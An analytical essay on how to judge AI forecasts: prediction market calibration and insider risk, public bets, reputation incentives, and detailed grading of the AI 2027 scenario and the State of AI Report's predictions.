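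The largest comparison is the million-question calibration study that Tabarrok welcomed, which Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published in PNAS in 2026. Of the four platforms studied, Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus has no trading. Forecasts were well calibrated across the platforms and in many of the twelve subject areas, which makes it hard to argue that calibration depends on financial risk. The study doesn't show that the platforms are equally informative, because their questions differ. Dickerson and colleagues also found that forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some "highly consequential areas".

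Decker asked what happens when more money enters an existing market. Larger markets weren't consistently more accurate, but comparing large and small markets can't isolate the effect of added money, because people bet on what interests them, and those events may be easier or harder to predict. He therefore used chance differences in which traders won their bets. For example, two Polymarket traders might take opposite sides of an election that the market prices at 50%, when one also bets on the weather in New York and the other on basketball. The winner will put some of the winnings into their other subject, so what is effectively a coin toss decides whether weather or basketball gets the extra money. Decker could trace this money because Polymarket's records show what each account traded.

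The extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) claims that more bettors make markets more accurate, and this result contradicts a simple reading of that claim. But Decker's experiment gave more money to existing traders who had learned nothing new. He thinks it possible, "even probable", that the prospect of a larger market leads people to build better forecasting methods over time. The result also can't show what prices would look like with no money at all.

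Several studies suggest that accuracy depends on who trades. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) describes a study that attributes the market's accuracy to about 3% of traders. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found smaller errors in markets with a wide gap between the prices buyers offer and sellers ask. Such a gap usually means there is little trading, and the paper attributes the smaller errors to niche markets attracting specialists and few casual gamblers.

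Prediction markets don't always attract specialists. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) reports that markets on disease did worse than simple statistical baselines and that their traders typically lacked training in epidemiology. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 292 million trades and found that calibration on Kalshi varies with the subject and the time left until the question resolves. A good overall record, built largely on other topics, therefore gives little assurance about an AI contract with two years to run, and it matters less than whether anyone who understands the question is trading.

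### Are these markets just gambling?

*No One Buys Corn in the Corn Market* (Recht, 2026) argues that prediction markets exist entirely for gambling. A food company can protect itself against a bad harvest by agreeing in advance on a price for next autumn's corn. Traders then began to buy and sell such agreements without wanting corn, and later to trade contracts on interest rates and other financial quantities. Recht sees bets on events as a further step, and says that prediction market companies now use academic arguments for these bets to escape state gambling laws. In his view, the prices are not probabilities in any reasonable sense and do not inform decisions.

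Hanson argued in 1990 that fools can join a market, but most lose their money and leave, so the people who remain have the most influence. Recent figures from Kalshi fit this description well. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups Kalshi's traders by how often they traded.

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of money traded | Return after fees |
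|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

One user in 500 does most of the trading, and only that group makes a profit. The price therefore mostly reflects people who trade constantly or by algorithm. This and the calibration results together are a good answer to Recht's claim that the prices aren't probabilities in practice.

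It is a weaker answer to his other complaints. Casual traders' losses help pay for the accuracy, and many people would object to funding a public information service that way. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* gives a recent example of how common such losses are. An accurate price is also useful only if it affects somebody's decision. In 2008 two dozen scholars, including Hanson, wrote in *Science* that these markets would help businesses and governments plan, but the evidence on calibration doesn't show that anyone has planned better because of them.

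### AI questions have insiders

Hanson was fairly relaxed about insider trading because "nature has no insiders or employees". Nobody can leak the mass of the neutrino before an experiment measures it. But many short-term questions about AI depend on a company's decisions, such as when to release a model, which benchmark scores to publish and when to submit a system to a leaderboard, so its employees may know the answer weeks before anyone else.

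US authorities arrested a Google security engineer in May 2026 over bets on Polymarket. They accuse him of using confidential data on what people were searching for to make more than $1 million, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* puts the alleged winnings at over $1.2 million and calls the charges novel. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss them. His defence is that he was just gambling, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

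Those bets were about search rankings, but a contract on the release date of Google's next AI model would give its staff the same opportunity. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a leak from a shrewd guess.

Insider trading arguably improves prices by revealing hidden information. If an engineer knows that a release is two weeks away and buys "yes" at 30 cents, everyone watching the price learns something. But the people who sold to her lose money, and once others suspect they are trading against insiders, they have good reason to stop. Hanson likewise advises against accepting odd bets from strangers, because the offer suggests that they know something. A market on AI releases could therefore become very accurate in the last few days but have almost no traders in the months before, when a forecast would have been most useful.

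Insiders may also be able to change the outcome they are betting on. Hanson worried that someone might blow up a particle accelerator to stop a result from coming out. An employee with a stake in a contract could influence its outcome much more easily, for example by delaying an announcement past midnight on the last day of the month.

Outsiders can tamper with the source that settles a contract, or threaten the people behind it. Polymarket used an online map from the Institute for the Study of War to settle a contract on the war in Ukraine. I2SC's *Prediction Markets for Science* (2026) reports that an unauthorised edit to the map showed a sudden Russian advance into Myrnohrad, and a few bettors made a 33,000% return. Servan-Schreiber mentions manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists in connection with other contracts. A contract on AI has the same weakness if it relies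 on a single leaderboard or a company's launch post, and companies sometimes revise those posts after publishing them.

The platforms have an interest in dealing with insider trading. An ABC News report on their efforts, *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), takes its headline from someone who sees it as a threat to their existence. A ban on trading by company staff would protect other traders, but it would also remove some of the people who know most about AI. For questions about release dates, that loss is probably acceptable. For questions such as whether a training method will keep working, a ban could exclude a large share of the world's experts.

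### Private bets

Two people can bet with each other without an exchange or a crowd, and they can write terms for claims that no market would list, but they have to trust each other to pay.

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world by the start of 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if it doesn't. Paying upfront makes a bet on extinction workable because the person who expects disaster can use the money beforehand.

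The bet amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so it is hard to infer Yudkowsky's beliefs from his acceptance. Suppose he could have borrowed $100 elsewhere at 3% above inflation. In 2030 he would then owe $147 instead of $200 if humanity survives, and nothing if it doesn't. The ordinary loan would therefore be better if he saw any chance of survival, and equally good if he were certain of doom. Caplan's acceptance is slightly more informative. If he could have earned a safe 2% above inflation, his $100 would have grown to about $129, so he needed to think there was at least a 65% chance that the world would survive and Yudkowsky would pay, which most people who worry about AI could also accept.

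Paul Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky about the Mathematical Olympiad was easier to test. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave an AI gold medal by 2025 a chance of at most 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. If they had traded a contract paying $1 for a gold medal at a price of 12 cents, each could have expected, by his own estimate, to gain at least 4 cents. An AI achieved gold in July 2025, so Yudkowsky had the better forecast, although he too may have put the chance below 50%.

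Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on a broader bet at the end of 2024. It lists ten tasks, including writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges decides. Unless he valued the publicity, Brundage should have accepted those odds only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91%.

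The ten tasks cover much more of what the two men disagree about than an Olympiad medal does. But because the cutoff is eight, Brundage would lose just the same whether AI managed seven tasks or none, even though seven would be much closer to the world he expected.

### What a won bet shows about the view behind it

The result of a bet supports a view only to the extent that the view made that result more likely than rival views did. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold at the Olympiad and Christiano gave it 8%, so the win was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had trusted the two men's judgment equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, which is a modest shift. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one.

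That evidence is about how well they predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Yudkowsky is better known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. A gold medal has little bearing on whether AI systems would want to do that, or whether people could stop them. Christiano could point out that the gold followed a silver the year before, which fits his general view that AI improves fairly steadily.

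Caplan's bet will provide even less evidence. Suppose one person gave AI catastrophe before 2030 a 30% chance and another gave it 1%. If humanity survives, the result favours the second person by 99 to 70, or about 1.4 to one. It wouldn't count against someone who expects the catastrophe in 2040. People will also only be able to check the outcome if Caplan wins, since nobody would be alive to see him lose.

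A bet can have a winner even when the evidence is a draw. The football experiment began as a wager between Servan-Schreiber and the economist Justin Wolfers, who bet a bottle of Californian wine against a French one that real money gives better predictions. After the full season, the play-money market ranked sixth and the real-money market eighth, so Wolfers sent the wine. A two-place gap among nearly 2,000 contestants is almost no evidence that either kind of market is better. The useful finding was that the two markets performed almost equally well, and it would have been just as useful if their ranks had been reversed.

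A long series of wins is stronger evidence, but still only about the kind of thing the person bet on. Hanson reported that Corbyn had won 80% of about 25 weather bets a month for half a year, and estimated the chance of doing this by luck at between one in 200 and one in 10²⁰, depending on how independent the bets were. Hanson asked why official forecasters wouldn't take the theory behind the bets seriously. Corbyn later became known for denying that humans are warming the climate, but the wins had shown, at most, that a bookmaker's odds on the next month's weather were wrong.

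Trading profits are also hard to interpret because, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out, they mix accuracy with timing, the size of the stakes and the trader's appetite for risk. They cite a 57-day trial in which six leading language models traded with real money and lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, but only 1.1% on average on Polymarket. The models' forecasting ability presumably did not depend on the site. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Luck alone is unlikely to explain that, but the founder did not expect to repeat it because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits. Easy profits reflect other people's poor pricing as well as the trader's good forecasts.

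## Published predictions, scorecards and reputation

Most people who make public predictions about AI have not entered a tournament or bet money on them. They mainly risk their reputation, which depends on which of their predictions other people remember and repeat.

When a specific prediction fails, people can easily keep citing it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Nobody could have faulted him for saying only that AI would change radiology, but AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) still lists his prediction among the failures ten years later.

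Friendly readers can make the opposite mistake and remember a mixed record as a perfect one. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario for the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander wrote of it in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, "He got it all right", then added that this wasn't literally true. The scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. Alexander had just written a new scenario with Kokotajlo, so he had an interest in how people saw the old one.

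### Why experts rarely say "I don't know"

Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don’t Know*, use a mathematical model to explain why experts who care about their reputation pretend to know things. In the model, a competent expert learns either the answer to a question or that the question is unanswerable, while an incompetent expert learns nothing. A client hears the expert's advice, acts on it, and later judges how likely the expert is to be competent.

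Suppose, for illustration, that half of all experts are competent, half of all questions are answerable, and each question has two equally likely answers. If everyone is honest, only competent experts facing answerable questions give an answer, which happens a quarter of the time. In the remaining cases experts say "I don't know", and only a third of those experts are competent. Saying "I don't know" therefore lowers an expert's reputation, meaning the probability that she is competent, from 50% to 33%.

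If she guesses instead, she has an even chance of being right, in which case the client will think she is competent. If she is wrong, the client learns that she didn't know. But a competent expert with an unanswerable question wouldn't have known either, so her reputation falls only to the same 33%. Guessing therefore gives her an average reputation of 67%, twice what she would get by admitting she doesn't know. Backus and Little prove that in their model, checking answers against events is never enough by itself to make experts admit ignorance.

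Confident guesses leave the client worse off. In the model, the best decision scores 1 and the worst scores 0. A client who knows that nobody has the answer can choose a middle course and score 0.75, while one who follows a confident guess scores 0.5 on average.

Backus and Little's remedy is for the client to check afterwards whether the question was answerable, for example by asking other experts. Competent experts then have a good reason to say "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, because only an incompetent expert would answer it. Incompetent experts can't tell which questions are unanswerable, so they may still risk an answer.

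This matters for AI because some of the questions journalists most like to ask, such as what year machines will match people at everything, may be impossible for anyone to answer. Whoever names the right year will look wise, and checking the date won't show whether they had any way of knowing it. The model covers only a single question. A long series of predictions would eventually expose a guesser, but few commentators make enough checkable predictions for that to happen.

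The psychologist Philip Tetlock found something similar in politics and economics. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analysed tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts, and the better known an expert was, the less accurate the forecasts tended to be. The correlation doesn't show whether fame makes people overconfident or producers prefer guests who sound sure. Either way, the experts the public hears from most are a poor guide to how well experts in general can forecast.

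### AI 2027 and its pace of progress

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and instead told a dated story full of numbers. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming, then its research, and become superintelligent during 2027.

A story this detailed was very unlikely to come true in full, since every added detail lowers its probability. The title also misled people about the date. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. Grading the story as a firm prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2027 therefore tests a claim they didn't make.

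In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions in their own scenario. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion by June, but OpenAI took until October. Lifland later gave the resulting score as 44%.

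The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified, a software benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the scenario's underlying model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in its published graph, which mistakenly rose faster than the model implied.

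Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. AI Futures Project therefore averaged within each category first, so that computing power would count only once, and got totals between 58% and 66%.

Made-up figures show how large the effect can be. If the seven computing predictions scored 100% and the other eight scored 55%, all fifteen would average 76%. If computing were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four scored 55%, the overall average would be 64%.

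The choice affects the forecast as well as the grade. The story's takeoff, its rapid climb from automated programming to superintelligence, begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would begin after 32 months, around December 2027. At 84%, it would begin after 25 months, around May 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo argue, reasonably, that computing power is less central than what AI can do with it. They also chose the figure less favorable to their forecast, which is some evidence of good faith.

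A more serious weakness is that a multiplier can turn almost any shortfall into a delay. The method includes a check on whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it doesn't specify what result would count as veering off. Someone who thinks AI will level off before it can automate research would see slow numbers as early evidence for that view, but under the multiplier the same numbers count as evidence that the story will happen later.

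The verbal predictions were harder to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of them on pace, but acknowledged that one passage, about how companies train their models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. In the scenario, OpenBrain was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas they thought the real leader was at most two months ahead. A commenter on the post gave only a B or B− to the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", because the scenario never specified how often.

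### How a later study changed the grade

The worst score, 17%, was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up its developers, though Kokotajlo and Lifland thought uplift had grown about as fast as they had expected.

The cause was an experiment that the evaluation group METR published after the scenario. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. AI Futures Project had assumed that AI was already a noticeable help in early 2025, and it lowered that estimate. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old one for the start.

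Suppose that in the scenario, AI makes programmers 20% faster at the start of a period and 40% faster at the end. Later evidence suggests that the true figures were 3% and 23%. The speedup rose by 20 points, as predicted. But a grader who measures from the old starting figure of 20% will count a gain of only 3 points, or 15% of the predicted pace.

Second Thoughts, a blog that argued uplift was the most important part of the forecast, took the 17% as a sign that the scenario was far behind. Kokotajlo replied there that the whole line had shifted down but its slope was similar. A reply to a reader in AI Futures Project's comments calls the grade "arguably" too harsh. Both readings have some merit, because the scenario misjudged the level of uplift in 2025 rather than its rate of growth, but a lower starting point still means that AI reaches any given level later.

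METR's evidence has since become less clear. METR (2026) reported a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first study took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The results therefore probably understate the benefit of AI, and METR calls them very weak evidence of how much the benefit has grown.

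Nobody has a good measurement of uplift, so the graders have to rely on their own estimates. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast. He treated a 4% speedup as a rough lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff in April had given an average of four times as fast. The same prediction could get almost any grade, depending on which estimate in that range a grader uses.

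### Newer grades and outside graders

Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note in July that the pace was more like 75%. By 16 August, AI Futures Project estimated it at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. Some of the rise reflects actual developments. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already written on Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of the scenario and that valuations had caught up with it.

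But the list of predictions had changed too. The August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had gone well. It also split uplift into two estimates, one for public models and one for models that companies use internally. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current speed of progress, but the new total is not a revision of the earlier grade, because the two cover different sets of predictions.

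In the August update, AI Futures Project is frank about its misses. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but nothing like that seems to have happened. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. AI Futures Project wonders whether it should have picked a better measure, because AI seems much more prominent than a year ago even though the survey shows no change. That may well be right, but forecasters have less reason to question a measure when it supports their predictions.

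Another prediction shows how much latitude graders have when no margin of error is stated. The scenario predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. An earlier version of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the gap at about four months, argued that the measure might understate it, and called the prediction "basically right". The current version gives seven months and the same verdict. Both figures are close to six, but nobody had specified in advance how large an error would make the prediction wrong.

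Outside graders have reached similar conclusions by different methods. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* put progress about one month behind the scenario's timeline. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by someone in Hamburg unconnected to the project, followed 53 predictions for a year.

| Status in April 2026 | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
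| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

In the tracker's headline figure, 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26%, and leaving the "emerging" and untestable ones out of the total gives 87%.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, co-wrote the AI timelines forecast that accompanied the scenario, so it is not fully independent, but it was more sceptical than Kokotajlo and Lifland at the time. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of the company's forecasters finds the parallels between the scenario and reality unnerving and moves the expected date for superhuman programming from 2032 to 2031. The forecaster also admits that it is hard to grade a story for accuracy.

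Some of the parallels are loose. In the scenario, OpenBrain sidelines or fires individual "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the US government labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026. In both cases a concern for safety looked like disloyalty, but the actors, the action and the date all differ. A critic could fairly call this a miss, and it shows how a specific prediction can become vague when somebody grades it.

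Different graders can also match the same event to different parts of the scenario. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, an ability that had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch quotes a passage from the scenario's "Late 2025" section about a model that becomes a good hacker in this way, which would make the event a few months late. The tracker matches the event to a later model in the scenario, from early 2027, and counts it as about a year early.

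### Forecasts or design documents?

Ben Recht thinks these gradings give credit for the wrong thing. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) says that scenarios like AI 2027 distil what engineers, executives and investors say they want to build, and that companies then receive trillions of dollars to build it. He calls the scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* had similarly described the story as "a variation of an OpenAI business plan".

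If Recht is right, the predictions that companies could fulfil themselves should have done better than the rest. The table sorts some of the predictions by who had the most influence over the result.

| Prediction | Who had most influence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | AI companies and their funders | Mostly on pace in February 2026 |
| A much larger training run than GPT-4.5's | AI companies | Probably none by the end of 2025 |
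| Security against criminal hackers and insiders | AI companies | Not reached by August 2026 |
| 85% on SWE-Bench Verified | AI companies, within technical limits | 74.5% |
| Revenue | Customers | Ahead |
| Hacking skill as a side effect of coding | Partly unplanned | A few months late or a year early |
| AI's prominence in public opinion | The public | Far behind |
| A merger of China's AI projects | The Chinese government | No sign of it |

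The first row and the last two fit the objection well, but the other five fit it less well. Companies could have tried a much larger training run or put more of their money into security, and apparently did not do enough of either. They worked hard on SWE-Bench Verified and still fell short. Customers spent more than the scenario predicted. In the tracker, predictions about capabilities and computing were mostly late, while those about security and government were often early, which is roughly the reverse of what a company plan would produce. (AI Futures Project disagrees that computing has mostly slipped.) This is a weak test because there are so few predictions and matching them to events takes so much judgment, but it doesn't support the claim that the scenario succeeded only where companies controlled the outcome.

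A defender can also reply that predicting whether a plan will work is real forecasting. Many well-funded plans fail, and someone who read the same speeches and decided that the executives were bluffing would have predicted revenue less accurately. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the scenario was not a recommendation and that their goal was accuracy.

Recht's objection is stronger as a point about what to compare the scenario with. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, so a forecaster who took them at their word would have done fairly well. AI 2027 deserves credit for what it got right beyond what those leaders predicted. That probably includes the unplanned hacking skill but not the growth in computing power. Neither provides much evidence about the later part of the story,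 in which AI systems pursue goals of their own.

If the future in the scenario depends on companies getting the money and permission to build it, investors and governments could prevent it by refusing. AI Futures Project has partly allowed for this since August 2026 by forecasting what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to test, because a delay would not count against them if somebody had deliberately slowed the work.

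### What a hit rate leaves out

The State of AI Report, a yearly review, has a much longer record. Since 2018 it has ended with predictions for the next twelve months, and each edition grades the previous one's. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

None of the predictions comes with a probability, so we can't tell whether 48% is good. Suppose three people had each assigned probabilities to the 69 predictions, with partial hits counted as misses. The first gave every prediction 90%, the second gave every prediction 48%, and the third gave 90% to those that came true and 10% to the rest.

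| Probabilities given | Hit rate of the list | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to all | 48% | 0.43 |
| 48% to all | 48% | 0.25 |
| 90% to the hits, 10% to the rest | 48% | 0.01 |

The first person is badly overconfident and the third is superb, but the published record would be the same for all three.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of its predictions were about unlikely events. Some were, such as the prediction that a video game generated by AI in real time would become the year's most-watched title on Twitch. Another was that the chip-equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion, when it ended the year at about $165 billion. But the report also lists hits that look much safer, including that challengers would fail to make a meaningful dent in Nvidia's position and that no self-driving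 company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, when the leader drove 1.45 million. A forecaster can raise a hit rate by adding predictions like these, and readers can't correct for this without knowing how likely each one seemed at the time.

The report grades its own predictions, publishes a reason for each verdict and invites readers to disagree. Some verdicts look generous. In 2021 it predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best existing one with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The model it cites scored 89.53% against 90.88% and had about a fifth of the parameters, so the prediction failed on both counts, but the report recorded a hit. It also gave a partial hit to a predicted investigation of an AI media company, explaining "Not yet, but there's still time". Yet it gave a miss to a predicted billion-dollar training run,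 even though it said to give that one "another year".

The accuracy page promises that nobody edits a prediction's wording after publication. But according to a note beside one hit, about a large AI company acquiring a chip company, the 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) includes a prediction about opposition to data centres that is officially only a partial hit, though it discloses the grade. One of the nine open forecasts reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many competing definitions, so the next edition's graders will have to decide what the prediction meant.

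Nathan Benaich, who leads the report, is a venture investor at Air Street Capital. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) says he has invested in AI companies since 2013, and *The Year AI Went Industrial* notes that he acknowledges unspecified conflicts of interest. An AI investor can gain from the attention bold predictions get and from readers' enthusiasm for the field. These incentives don't show that the grades are biased, and publishing 23 misses is more than most investors do.

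The report scored highest on industry, at 75% when partial hits count as half, and lowest on geopolitics and investment, at 38% each. This seems to fit Recht's view that what AI companies do is easier to predict than what others do. But the two weakest subjects had only four graded forecasts each, so turning one miss into a hit would have raised either score from 38% to 63%.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 include probabilities, so readers know what to compare the results with. For each of five subjects, Planned Obsolescence gives one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If she is well calibrated, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Completing all ten would show that she had been too cautious. In August she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster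 than she had predicted. Ten forecasts are too few to measure her calibration well.

### Ledgers of other people's predictions

Some websites grade predictions by people who never agreed to take part. These sites don't rely on people to publish their own records, which those with the worst records have the least reason to do. But whoever runs the site chooses which claims to include and how to word the test.

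AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of eleven, and only one had come true. The four misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code. Bold claims attract more attention than cautious ones and are more likely to be wrong, so a collection of the loudest will have a low hit rate even if most people who forecast AI are sensible. Its 20% hit rate can't be compared with the State of AI Report's 48%, because the report's figure covers everything a single group predicted rather than a selection of famous claims by many people.

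The ledger's test for Hinton's prediction is the number of radiologists. In the United States it rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, so the advice to stop training them was clearly bad, and the ledger's verdict on it is fair. But Hinton's stated reason was that deep learning would do better than radiologists, and that claim needs a separate test. A headcount doesn't measure it, because AI might have matched radiologists at reading scans while hospitals still needed people for the rest of the job.

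Its one hit is also misleading. The ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, although he had only put the chance at 16% or more. If his forecast was exactly 16%, its Brier score is a poor 0.71. Recording a hit therefore credits him with confidence he didn't express. If no AI had won, the ledger could just as easily have recorded a miss, even though he would have been right to doubt it.

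Other collections handle selection differently. *2025 in AI predictions* covers a wider range of claims, including one of Jessica Taylor's own, which she marks as false because she had underestimated language models. AI Prophecy Index marks a claim right or wrong only when the public record is specific enough, and leaves unresolved claims out of its hit rate. This is fairer than forcing a verdict on an ambiguous claim, but commentators who are always vague never receive a hit rate, so they avoid the zero given to someone whose only precise prediction was wrong.

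## Why a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a test

A person who knows nothing about AI can publish a falsifiable prediction and be almost certain that events will not contradict it. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions about the coming year, such as whether each of ten benchmark scores will pass a threshold. The answers can form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences. The person picks one sequence at random and predicts that it will not happen. Whatever the answers turn out to be, the prediction has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false.

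Olszewski and Sandroni (2011), in *Falsifiability*, concluded that demanding falsifiable theories can't keep out forecasters who know nothing. In their model, a tester called Alice wants a theory from a would-be expert called Bob. Bob is either informed, meaning he knows the true probability of every outcome, or uninformed, meaning he knows nothing about the process that produces the data. Alice can't tell which he is, so she offers him a contract. She pays Bob for a theory that calls at least one outcome impossible, as Popper would want, and Bob pays a large penalty if that outcome occurs. He can also refuse the contract and get nothing.

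Suppose the payment is $10 and the penalty is $5,000. Bob is an extreme pessimist in the model, so he judges each choice by its expected result under the worst possible course of events. If he chooses a particular sequence to rule out, the worst case is that it happens and he loses $4,990. If he picks the sequence at random, his expected penalty is $5,000 ÷ 1,024, or about $4.88, whatever happens. He therefore expects to gain about $5.12 and accepts.

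If Alice raised the penalty above $10,240, an uninformed Bob would refuse, but an informed Bob might refuse too. If he knows that the ten answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses, every sequence has a 1 in 1,024 chance, and he faces the same risk as someone who knows nothing. Alice doesn't know how predictable the answers are, so she needs terms that an informed expert would accept in every case, and an uninformed one will accept those terms too. Her demand also forces an honest expert to call something impossible when he knows it isn't.

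Popper might reply that ruling out one sequence in 1,024 is hardly risky. Suppose Alice insists that Bob rule out 512 of them. If he chooses them at random, his prediction will fail half the time. An expert who knows that the answers are coin tosses will also fail half the time, so the expert will accept only if the penalty is no more than twice the payment. The uninformed Bob will accept the same terms because he faces the same odds.

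### Testing for longer does not help

In the full model, Bob must announce his theory at the start, and Alice can keep testing it on unlimited data. A theory is now a rule that takes all outcomes so far and returns probabilities for the next one. It is falsifiable if, after any history, it assigns zero probability to some continuation.

Olszewski and Sandroni show how Bob can still protect himself. He divides the future into longer and longer blocks and rules out one randomly chosen sequence in each. If the blocks contain 10, 11, 12 and so on yes-or-no outcomes, the chances that the ruled-out sequence occurs are 1/1,024, 1/2,048, 1/4,096 and so on. Over infinitely many blocks, these chances add up to 1/512. If the first block has 21 outcomes instead, the total is less than one in a million. Bob would then come out slightly ahead on average, even with a payment of $1 and a penalty of $1 million.

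Several of the model's assumptions are deliberately unrealistic in Alice's favour. Her data never run out, she can set any penalty, and Bob expects the worst. If the contract fails to deter him under these conditions, it will not deter a more optimistic impostor who faces a smaller penalty and a shorter test.

### Paying for success fails too

Alice could instead reward Bob when the data support his theory. Olszewski and Sandroni call this a verification contract. Bob may pay Alice a fee at the start, but any later payments must go from Alice to Bob.

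Suppose Alice tests Bob on one yes-or-no question with a proper scoring rule. She charges him a fee to take part, then pays him $1 minus his squared error. If Bob knows that the chance of a yes is p and reports it, he expects to receive 1 − p(1 − p) dollars. This is lowest, at 75 cents, when p is 50%, so an informed Bob will accept for every value of p only if the fee is 75 cents or less. But an uninformed Bob can say 50% and receive exactly 75 cents whatever the outcome, so he will accept that fee too.

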